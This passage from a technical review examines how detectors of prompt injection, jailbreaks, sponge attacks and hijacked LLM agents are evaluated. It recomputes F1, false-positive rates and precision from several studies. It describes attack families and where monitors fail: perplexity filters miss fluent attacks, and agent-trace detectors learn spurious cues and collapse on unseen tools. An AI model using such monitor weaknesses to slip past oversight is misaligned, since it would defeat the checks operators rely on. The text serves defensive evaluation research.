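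GCG attacks are fairly long because each is a full request with a string added. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length, which removed nearly all the false alarms. On their test data, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

Perplexity filters also missed many fluent prompt injections in the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The team set thresholds for an FPR of at most 1% and inserted fluent instructions into the data for seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. Depending on the task, the plain filter missed 77% to 100% of the altered texts and the windowed filter 40% to 99%. The altered texts were still well written, so their perplexity stayed low. These results are three years old and cover one way of building injections, but later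 tests on other fluent attacks are consistent with them.

### How the mix of attacks changes F1

A detector can miss every attack of one kind and still get a high summary score. Alon and Kamfonas report F2, an F-measure that favours recall. Their classifier scored 94.2% on the full test and 99.1% without the human-written jailbreaks. Together with the published counts, these scores imply about one false alarm on roughly 26,000 benign prompts and an F1 of 0.96 on the full test. The classifier missed every human-written jailbreak, but these were only 6% of the attacks. If they had been half of the attacks, its F1 would have been about 0.66.

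Alon and Kamfonas report this failure and give separate counts for the two kinds of attack. Many papers give only the summary score, so readers cannot see how results differ between the two.

The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical detector with a recall of 0.99 on non-semantic attacks, a recall of 0.20 on semantic attacks and an FPR of 0.02. Each test set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, so the detector raises 20 false alarms on each.

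| Non-semantic attacks | Semantic attacks | Attacks caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 100 | 911 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 500 | 595 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 900 | 279 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.33 |

The attack share is 50% in every row, so adjusting F1 for it, as described earlier, would not explain why the scores differ. The detector's recall on each kind of attack is also constant. Only the proportion of the two kinds changes, and that usually depends on how many examples of each the team assembling the test could find or generate. Automated search can easily generate hundreds of non-semantic attacks, whereas people have to write or collect many of the semantic ones. Alon and Kamfonas had 1,407 non-semantic attacks and 79 semantic ones.

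The mix of attacks can also change which of two detectors has the higher F1. Suppose a second detector has a recall of 0.85 on both kinds of attack and the same FPR of 0.02. Its F1 is 0.91 in every row of the table. This is higher than the first detector's F1 whenever fewer than about 82% of the attacks are non-semantic. At 90%, the first detector has the higher F1, although it misses 80% of the semantic attacks.

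Developers who use F1 to decide what to improve may make different decisions depending on the mix of attacks in the test set. Raising the first detector's recall on semantic attacks from 0.20 to 0.60 increases F1 by 0.02 on the 900/100 mix and by 0.34 on the 100/900 mix. Developers who tested only on the 900/100 mix would probably conclude that the improvement wasn't worth the effort.

### The SHIELD study

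In their January 2026 paper on SHIELD, Sivaroopan and colleagues report F1 separately for four sets of sponge attacks, so a large set cannot hide a poor result on a small one. SHIELD checks each query in the three stages outlined earlier:

1. It rejects the query if its similarity to any sponge prompt in the database exceeds 0.6.
2. It takes the database entries most similar to the query and looks for exact fragments of them inside it.
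3. It gives the query to a judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, together with an instruction and the examples retrieved in the first stage.

A query that passes all three stages goes to the target model.

SHIELD also has an update loop, which starts when an attack passes all the checks and makes the target model produce an abnormally long output. A component called the Knowledge Updater Agent compares the attack with stored descriptions of known types. It then runs parts of the query on an isolated copy of the target model to find the smallest part that causes the long output, and adds that part to the database. If the attack matches no known type, the agent also writes a new description.

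A new description triggers the Prompt Optimization Agent, which revises the judge's instruction. A language model writes a set of candidate instructions, and the agent measures the F1 of each on validation data. The agent then selects candidates at random, favoring those with higher F1, and shows them to the language model as examples for the next set. The cycle stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the score no longer improves. The judge's weights stay the same. For EOGen, this search raised F1 by about 30 percentage points over an instruction the researchers wrote by hand.

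The four attack sets differ in their methods and in the access to the target model they require. GCG-DoS requires the model's weights. EOGen uses an evolutionary search over the model's vocabulary, and RL-GOAL uses reinforcement learning to train a network to write prompts that lead to outputs of a chosen length. AutoDoS generates fully fluent prompts and works without access to the model's internals. It is the only fully semantic set of the four, so all the study's conclusions about fluent sponge attacks depend on one generator.

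Sivaroopan and colleagues pooled the benign inputs from five public benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems;
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage;
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects;
- HumanEval, 164 programming tasks;
- GPQA, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The SHIELD study compared SHIELD with the perplexity filter of Alon and Kamfonas and with a "harm filter", a language model that classifies the query without retrieved examples. *LLM Self Defense* (2023) introduced the harm filter to find harmful text in a model's response, but the SHIELD study used it to check the user's prompt for attempts to waste computation. The table gives F1 in percent, with LLaMA2 as the target model.

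| Detector | AutoDoS | GCG-DoS | EOGen | RL-GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 36.51 | 96.07 | 95.77 | 99.19 |
| Harm filter | 87.57 | 96.86 | 81.34 | 93.71 |
| SHIELD | 100.00 | 99.85 | 95.32 | 99.60 |

The perplexity filter does very well on GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL and badly on AutoDoS, as expected from its 2023 results. Its F1 score on AutoDoS is 36.51, far below the 67 that flagging every input would score on a balanced test. Its score of 95.77 on EOGen suggests that a sequence of familiar words can be very improbable as a whole.

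In the paper's table, SHIELD's F1 on EOGen is 0.45 points below the perplexity filter's, although SHIELD consistently has the highest F1 according to the paper's text. The gap may be only a few prompts, but an operator who expected only EOGen attacks would have little reason to pay for a language-model judge. The text also gives SHIELD's advantage over the baselines as "up to 3–14%". That matches its lead over the harm filter, but compared with the perplexity filter, SHIELD ranges from 0.45 points behind on EOGen to 63 points ahead on AutoDoS.

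Including AutoDoS changes which baseline has the higher mean F1. Over the other three sets, the perplexity filter averages 97.0 and the harm filter 90.6. With AutoDoS included, the means fall to 81.9 and 89.9, and SHIELD's lead over the perplexity filter grows from 1.2 points to 16.8.

#### What the F1 scores leave open

The paper doesn't report the number of attacks and benign inputs or a separate FPR, so readers cannot tell how many of the errors were missed attacks and how many were false alarms. For example, the harm filter's F1 score on AutoDoS was 87.57. If the classes were balanced, the filter could have caught every attack and blocked 28% of the benign inputs, or blocked no benign inputs and missed 22% of the attacks, or done anything in between.

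F1 equals 2r / (1 + r + a), where r is recall and a is the number of false alarms per attack. Since a cannot be negative, recall is at least F1/(2 − F1), whatever the class sizes. The harm filter caught at least 78% of the AutoDoS prompts, and the perplexity filter at least 22%. SHIELD's F1 of 100.00 means that it missed no attacks and raised no false alarms, apart from any errors hidden by rounding. On EOGen, SHIELD caught at least 91% of the attacks, but the number of false alarms is unknown.

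The harm filter's scores on the other attack sets would narrow this range if the filter had used the same instruction and benign inputs each time. In a balanced test, its F1 of 96.86 on GCG-DoS implies an FPR of at most 6.5%. With the same limit on AutoDoS, its recall would be between 78% and 83%, and most of its errors would be missed attacks. But its instruction may well have changed between attack sets. An appendix says the filter looks for requests that ask for many responses or detailed explanations, and this description closely resembles the instruction that SHIELD's optimiser produced for AutoDoS.

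In an example from the same appendix, the harm filter wrongly flagged a harmless combinatorics problem because the user asked for a detailed solution. SHIELD's judge, which was also given examples of real attacks, let it pass. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a request for detail is an unreliable sign of an attack, since honest users often ask for it. The five benign sources are mostly exam questions with short answers, and they contain few hard negatives such as an honest request for a long report.

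#### How SHIELD's data and tuning were arranged

Before the test, Sivaroopan and colleagues added 15 randomly chosen prompts of each attack type in the table to SHIELD's database. These samples help the similarity search directly, and the judge also receives retrieved examples. The paper does not mention removing test prompts that closely resemble the stored ones. Neither baseline retrieves examples, so SHIELD's lead reflects both its design and the stored samples.

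The researchers also used labelled examples of these attacks to choose the judge's instruction. The optimiser searched for the instruction with the highest F1 on validation data, and the researchers then tested that instruction on separate data so that luck in the search would not inflate the score. But if the validation and test prompts come from the same four generators, the instruction can still rely on patterns specific to those generators.

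To set the similarity threshold, they examined 100 validation prompts for EOGen on LLaMA2. They chose 0.6, which flagged no benign prompt in the sample, over a less cautious threshold that gave the highest F1. The sample is too small to support their claim that this gives normal users strong guarantees of correctness. Even if all 100 prompts had been benign, zero false alarms would be compatible with an FPR of up to 3.6% at 95% confidence. At least some of the prompts must have been attacks, so the upper limit is higher than that.

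EOGen and RL-GOAL come from the paper by Manu and colleagues, whose eight authors all co-wrote the SHIELD paper too. They therefore tested their defence partly on attacks they had designed themselves. They could have known what those attacks look like, which may or may not have influenced their choices.

The evidence that SHIELD can learn a new attack type is weaker than its F1 results. An appendix describes a system that has encountered only GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL and then receives an AutoDoS prompt. All three stages miss it, the update loop stores the prompt and revises the judge's instruction, and the judge later detects a differently worded AutoDoS prompt. The example illustrates how the system should work, but the appendix doesn't report how many AutoDoS prompts were tried or the recall before and after the update. Sivaroopan and colleagues do measure the update loop on a pool of all four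 attack types, where it shifts many detections from the judge to the two faster stages, which shows a gain in speed on known types. A test of learning would need to leave AutoDoS out of the database and the tuning data, let SHIELD miss a given number of AutoDoS prompts, and then report recall on others it had never seen.

### An audit with only semantic attacks

Pratap and colleagues published an audit in August 2026 that tests six defences on semantic jailbreaks alone. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, added some of their own, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. None of the prompts was developed against a particular defence. Llama Guard 3, a safeguard model, labelled whether each response complied with the harmful request, and three people checked a subset of the labels. The audit has 13,800 records, counting all settings and a separate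 test of longer conversations.

The audit's main measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that end in a harmful response. This rate depends on the target model as well as the defence, so it cannot be converted into recall. The audit also includes no benign prompts, so it cannot be used to compute F1.

Four of the six models (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) refused all 100 attacks without any defence. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for the five defences the team tested on single prompts.

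| Defence | How it works | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | answers ten copies with random character changes and takes a majority vote | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-Check | removes text from the end and runs a safety filter on each remainder | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | masks 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in, and votes over seven copies | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |
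| Semantic Smoothing | rewrites the prompt seven times with the same meaning and takes a majority vote | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | flags improbable text | 11 | 52 | 11.5 |

No defence could reduce the success rate on the four models that already refused every attack, so the evidence for any benefit comes from Phi-4 and Granite. Averaging over all six models makes every improvement look small. Keeping only attacks that succeed against the target, as Zhang and colleagues did for JailGuard, would have left 56 attacks for Granite, 24 for Phi-4 and none for the other four.

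Pratap and colleagues conclude that no defence protects consistently, and that defences sometimes make a model less safe. The table supports the first claim. Self-Denoised Smoothing produced the clearest improvement, lowering Granite's figure from 56% to 28%. That drop is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but the same defence did not help Phi-4.

The claim about harm is less secure. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the success rate was higher than without a defence. The largest increase was Phi-4's, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM (p-value about 0.03), but one or two of 30 comparisons would reach that level by chance, and the team did not correct for this. Gemma's success rate rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts and so cannot cause a jailbreak. Differences between runs or labelling errors must explain that increase, and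 they could explain some of the others too.

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. These records are the same 100 prompts counted for six models at five thresholds, so they give much less certainty than 3,000 separate attacks would. At 95% confidence, the detector might still catch up to 3.6% of similar prompts. Pratap and colleagues attribute the result to the attacks' low perplexity, which agrees with the findings on human-written jailbreaks, fluent injections and AutoDoS. However, the detector would also have flagged nothing if its thresholds were too high for any text to reach. Running the detector on a few GCG attacks would have ruled this out.

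The sixth defence monitors a conversation and raises an alarm when suspicion builds up over several turns. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which the attacker spread a harmful request over several messages. These attacks succeeded in 42.1% of conversations, and the rate ranged from 5.0% for OLMo to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models had refused every single-prompt attack. A detector's recall on single semantic prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of its recall on semantic attacks spread over a conversation.

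The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks and in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations. Pratap and colleagues report this as a recall of 12.1%, a precision of 36.9% and an FPR of 15.1%, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Flagging every conversation would have given an F1 of 0.59. They describe all 6,000 conversations as attacks but count an alarm as false if the attack failed. If failed attacks also count as positives, recall is 13.8% and there are no false alarms, because the test set contains no honest conversations.

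## Benign examples and rare attacks

The false-positive rate (FPR) is an average over the benign inputs in a test, just as recall is an average over the attacks. It depends on how many of those inputs are hard negatives, harmless texts that resemble attacks in wording, topic or form. If hard negatives make up a fraction h of the benign set, then

FPR = (1 − h) × (FPR on easy inputs) + h × (FPR on hard negatives).

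Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of easy benign inputs and 40% of hard negatives. With no hard negatives in the benign set, its FPR is 1% and its F1 on a balanced test is 0.97. If a tenth of the benign inputs are hard negatives, the FPR rises almost fivefold to 4.9%, but F1 only falls to 0.95.

Everyday chat and exam questions, such as those in SHIELD's benign set, are easy for most detectors to classify because they share few words or topics with attacks. Hard negatives often come from people doing ordinary work. A security trainer may ask how prompt injection works, and a programmer may ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning. A manager's request for a very long, detailed report resembles a sponge attack.

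### Trigger words and NotInject

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, use the term over-defence for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks. They built NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts, to measure it.

Li and Liu ranked the words in a collection of known injections and in one of ordinary user inputs by frequency, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing the resulting trigger words. There are 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu reviewed them all by hand.

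The table shows the percentage of inputs that each detector flagged. The other benign inputs and the attacks come from public benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject | Other benign inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 |
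| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |

Li and Liu report that their own detector, InjecGuard (which they later renamed PIGuard), beats the best earlier open-source detector, ProtectAI v2, by 30.8%. This is a relative gain in the mean of three accuracies, which is 63.8% for ProtectAI v2 and 83.5% for InjecGuard, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

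They also describe ProtectAI v2's accuracy of 56.6% on NotInject as close to random guessing. That comparison doesn't work because NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 100%. Llama Guard 3 raised only one false alarm on NotInject, but it missed 72% of the attacks. A false positive rate on hard negatives is only informative alongside the recall at the same threshold.

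To reduce over-defence, Li and Liu fed every token in InjecGuard's vocabulary to the trained detector, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, then retrained the detector with those texts added. The false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

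On the other benign inputs, the FPR fell only from 18.6% to 14.3%. The same model wrote both the 1,000 training texts and NotInject, using the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. The similarity between the two sets may therefore explain some of the larger improvement on NotInject.

Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may not cover the variety of real requests, particularly in fields such as healthcare and finance. *CAPTURE* (2025) partly addresses this gap by placing NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests from six application domains, but a language model wrote these requests too.

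### PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench*, by Shire and Kim, compares hard negatives written for a test with hard negatives found in public data. Its main corpus has 35,000 prompts, split into training, validation and test data. All paraphrases of a source prompt are in the same split. The test data contain 2,070 attacks and 1,848 ordinary benign prompts, mostly public instructions that GPT-4o-mini reworded.

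A separate set has 1,472 hard benign prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from three public collections of chats and instructions, choosing prompts that mention topics such as security or system prompts, whether or not any detector had flagged them. The other 600 were written for the benchmark in eight equal groups, including security lessons, analyses of attacks and harmless role-play.

Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether 199 of them were benign. Both annotators belonged to the project, but labelling errors would have to be far more common than this result suggests to explain the false alarms in the next table. Four other test sets cover disguised attacks, unfamiliar subject areas, changes of format and a more even mix of attack types.

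| Detector | F1 on test data | FPR, ordinary benign | FPR, public hard negatives | FPR, written hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 4.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 6% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors on the benchmark's own training data and used the last two as released, so comparing the two groups by F1 is unfair. The ordinary FPRs for the last two can be calculated from their published F1 and recall.

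DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, has the highest F1 but flags almost a third of the public hard negatives. If an equal number of these replaced the ordinary benign prompts in the test data, its F1 would fall from 0.99 to 0.87.

DeBERTa's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.9985 on the test data, so it ranks attacks above ordinary benign prompts almost perfectly. However, those data do not include the hard benign set. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the hard benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold slightly from the usual 0.5 would not remove the false alarms that score 0.9 or more.

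Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1. None of the three detectors, in any of five training runs, had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public hard negatives. DeBERTa came closest, with an average FPR of 22.6% at its most favourable threshold.

They suspect that the detectors rely on vocabulary and sentence forms that attacks share with honest discussions of security. A simple set of keyword rules gives some support to this idea, since it caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the test data but flagged 22.9% of the hard benign prompts. Among the public hard negatives, DeBERTa flagged 59% of prompts with constructions such as assigning the model a persona, and 25% of the rest.

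Adding 419 written hard negatives to the training data cut DeBERTa's FPR on the written prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its FPR on the public prompts barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Smaller additions of 100 to 300 prompts gave no better results on the public prompts. A developer who tested the retrained detector only on written hard negatives would conclude that over-defence was solved. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on public hard negatives would help.

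Benign text can also be hard to classify when it doesn't mention security. DistilBERT, a smaller language model, flagged 0.2% of benign medical questions but 25% of texts from the European Court of Human Rights, although the rate for the legal texts varied widely between training runs. Format also matters. When Shire and Kim surrounded hard benign prompts with more text, as in a long retrieved document, DeBERTa flagged 80% of them.

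Shire and Kim caution that an FPR from such a stress set is not a forecast of the rate in deployment, because they selected the prompts for topic or wording and an operator's honest traffic may contain few like them. If 1% of honest requests resemble the public hard negatives and the rest resemble the ordinary prompts, DeBERTa's overall FPR is 1.5%. If 20% resemble the hard negatives, it is 7.3%. The choice of public data also adds uncertainty, since DeBERTa's FPR was 4.7% on prompts from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions, and 37.0% on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

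### Precision when attacks are rare

Even a low FPR can produce many false alarms for each real one if almost all traffic is benign. With the same symbols as in the F1 formula (p for the attack share, r for recall and f for the FPR),

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Dividing real alarms by false alarms gives a simpler form:

real alarms / false alarms = (r/f) × p/(1 − p).

The first factor, r/f, is measured on the test set, and the second depends on the traffic. If there are 999 benign inputs for every attack, recall must be 999 times the FPR for half of the alarms to be real.

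Shire and Kim calculate precision for their two fine-tuned detectors at three ratios.

| Benign inputs to attacks | 90:10 | 99:1 | 999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.893 | 0.431 | 0.070 |
| DistilBERT | 0.813 | 0.284 | 0.038 |

DeBERTa's figures correspond to a recall of about 0.99 and an FPR of about 1.3% on ordinary benign prompts. Its precision therefore falls to 0.070 even though the calculation includes no hard negatives.

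If a service receives 100,000 inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, DeBERTa would catch 99 attacks and raise about 1,310 false alarms at these rates. If 5% of the honest inputs resembled the public hard negatives, of which DeBERTa flags 33% at this threshold, false alarms would rise to about 2,880 and precision would fall to 0.033. Those inputs, from people asking about security, would account for 57% of the false alarms.

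These results seem surprising because people tend to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and neglect how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to systems that detect computer break-ins. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), begins with a medical example. In it, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

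Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day. He groups them into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumes that two events are intrusions. A detector that catches both and has an FPR of 0.1% raises about 100 false alarms, so 2% of its alarms are real. For 66% of alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be 0.001%. At that FPR, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, so precision depends much more on false alarms than on misses.

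Axelsson worried that a security officer would soon ignore such a system. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of people who run power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

This concern applies directly when an analyst reviews each flagged prompt. If the detector blocks prompts automatically, nobody needs to trust the alarms, and low precision only means that most blocked prompts are benign. An operator might accept that if the false positive rate is low enough and users can easily rephrase their prompts.

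### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, argue that a deployable detector needs an extremely low FPR because most inputs are benign. They recommend choosing a target FPR, setting the threshold to meet it, and reporting recall at that threshold. They applied this method to several existing detectors and to their own, also called PromptShield, which they built from different language models. The test set had about 24,000 inputs, including ordinary chats, application requests and injections.

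| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

AUROC is a poor guide to recall at these thresholds. The DeBERTa version has a slightly higher AUROC than the FLAN-T5 version but catches far fewer attacks at a 1% FPR. PromptGuard has a higher AUROC than InjecGuard but lower recall at a 1% FPR. The choice of target FPR can also change the ranking. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low FPRs, although PromptGuard catches more attacks at 0.1%.

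The next table applies the Llama version's results to the earlier traffic of 100,000 inputs, 100 of which are attacks. The last column gives that version's F1 on a balanced test at the same thresholds.

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 on this traffic | F1 on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 0.09 | 0.16 | **0.97** |
| 0.5% | 88 | 500 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
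| 0.1% | 65 | 100 | 0.40 | **0.49** | 0.79 |
| 0.05% | 48 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

A developer who chose among these thresholds by F1 on a balanced test set would pick 1% and get about ten false alarms for every attack caught. The 0.1% threshold would cut false alarms by 90% but miss 30 more attacks a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack can do.

Fixing the FPR does not make results from different studies comparable, because a detector needs a different threshold to reach 1% on an easy benign set than on a difficult one. Meta reported 71% recall for PromptGuard at a 1% FPR on its own evaluation, whereas Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. The attacks also differed, so the benign inputs may explain only part of the gap.

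Results also depend on what a study counts as benign. Jacob and colleagues treat all chat prompts as benign because a user is unlikely to inject instructions into their own conversation. They removed toxic chats, but any remaining jailbreak would count as benign. PromptGuard is designed to detect both jailbreaks and injections, so they counted only its injection label. Measured this way, it had an FPR of 2.9% at the default threshold, compared with 73.2% on the ordinary benign inputs in Li and Liu's test. Because the benign inputs also differed, the two studies do not show how much of the difference comes from the counting rule.

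Measuring a very low FPR also requires a large benign set. Even if all 24,000 test inputs had been benign, an FPR of 0.05% would mean only 12 false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 0.09%. NotInject, with 339 prompts, is much too small, since zero false alarms would still be compatible with an FPR of about 1%.

Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data and write that they should have used validation data. An operator has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic, so the actual false positive rate may differ from the target.

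### Detectors of hijacked agents

A hijacked agent acts through its tools, so some detectors look for signs of an attack in its trace, the record of its tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests such detectors on finished sessions. An alarm sends the session to an analyst, so lower precision means more of the analyst's time is wasted on false alarms.

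Abbasi and colleagues run most of their tests on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. One detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which here uses how often the agent called each tool and features such as the number of calls. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it has an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and an FPR of 19.2%.

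Half of the test sessions are attacks, and the detector's F1 is about 0.79. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and F1 would fall to 0.14. An analyst would receive 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about 15 of them real.

The choice of benign traces also has a large effect. The detector flags 11.8% of plain benign traces and 38.7% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of the benign traces in the test.

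| Benign side of the test | FPR | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain benign traces only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| Mix used in the test | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold across the rows, although the detector, threshold and attack share stay the same. A precision figure therefore means little unless the paper also describes the benign inputs. Reporting the false positive rate for each kind of benign input would let readers calculate precision for their own mix of inputs.

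#### Unseen tools

A company may give its agents new tools after training the detector. Abbasi and colleagues measured this with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool also found in the training data. They lowered the coverage in steps by hiding tool names and compared three detectors.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all known | FPR, none known |
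|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The order of the detectors reverses completely between tests where all tools are known and tests where none are, with the detector that ignores tool names moving from worst to best. The rankings cross when roughly 50% of the tools are known, so the detector with the best test score may be the wrong choice if half of an agent's tools are new.

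The sequence model represents every unfamiliar tool with an "unknown" symbol. No training trace contained that symbol, so the model never learned how to treat it. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced 20% of the tool names in the training data with the symbol, AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and it did not fall when all tools were known. The FPR stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage.

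Even with this change, a detector can still perform poorly on new domains. Another detector encodes the full text of each step, so it has no untrained symbol. When it was tested on domains left out of training, its FPR rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, and it caught only 35% of the attacks in the banking domain. Thresholds need checking on local traffic even when the detector can read new tool names.

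#### Transfer to another benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also took detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded sessions from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. All performed at about chance level, with AUROCs from 0.473 to 0.520. When they trained the same kinds of detector on other AgentDojo tasks instead, the AUROCs ranged from 0.741 to 0.996. The AgentDojo sessions therefore contain usable signals, but training on AgentDrift did not enable the detectors to use them.

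A detector based on word frequencies showed the largest contrast. It had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms on AgentDrift, but an AUROC of only 0.520 when transferred to AgentDojo. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training traces and only 5% of the attacked ones, an accident of how the traces were generated. In AgentDojo, five fixed strings separate nearly all successful attacks from benign sessions. A detector can score very well on either benchmark by learning such cues, without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

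AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues did not train it on either benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so these results may be too high.

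Even when the monitor ranked sessions well, most of its alerts could be false. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its own decision rule would give a precision of 0.096 on AgentDojo with Llama. With Claude, precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift. The 0.320 estimate comes from a test with only 392 benign sessions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591. The two benchmarks differ in tools, tasks and the definition of a successful attack, so the study's results are not enough to identify which of these differences caused the trained detectors to fail.

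### Reporting results when the attack share is unknown

These precision figures all assume an attack share, and nobody knows the real share for most services. Shire and Kim call a 999:1 ratio realistic but give no traffic data to support it. Axelsson noted that figures on real intrusion attempts were hard to obtain. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of an organisation's sessions.

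Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to see how it affects the results.

The attack share also depends on what counts as one input. If an agent reads 50 tool outputs in a session and one contains an injection, attacks make up 2% of the outputs, but the whole session is compromised. Similarly, with an FPR of 1% per output and independent errors, 39% of benign sessions with 50 outputs would have at least one false alarm. A paper should therefore state whether its rates refer to prompts, tool outputs or sessions.

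Researchers who don't know the attack share can still report recall, the FPR for each kind of benign input, and the number of inputs behind each rate. They can then calculate precision over a range of plausible shares. Abbasi and colleagues suggest doing this for shares of 1% to 10% in agent sessions, with confidence intervals. They also calculate the area under the precision-recall curve at each share. For the logistic regression, this area is 0.523 at a 10% attack share and 0.232 at 2%.

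Another useful figure is the attack share at which half of all alarms are real. Setting rp equal to f(1 − p) gives

p = f / (r + f).

This break-even share is 20% for the logistic regression, 1.3% for Shire and Kim's DeBERTa on ordinary benign prompts, and 0.15% for the Llama version of PromptShield at an FPR of 0.1%. An operator who is confident that attacks are rarer than the break-even share can expect most alarms to be false, even without knowing the exact rate. The three figures come from different test data, so they can't be used to rank the detectors.

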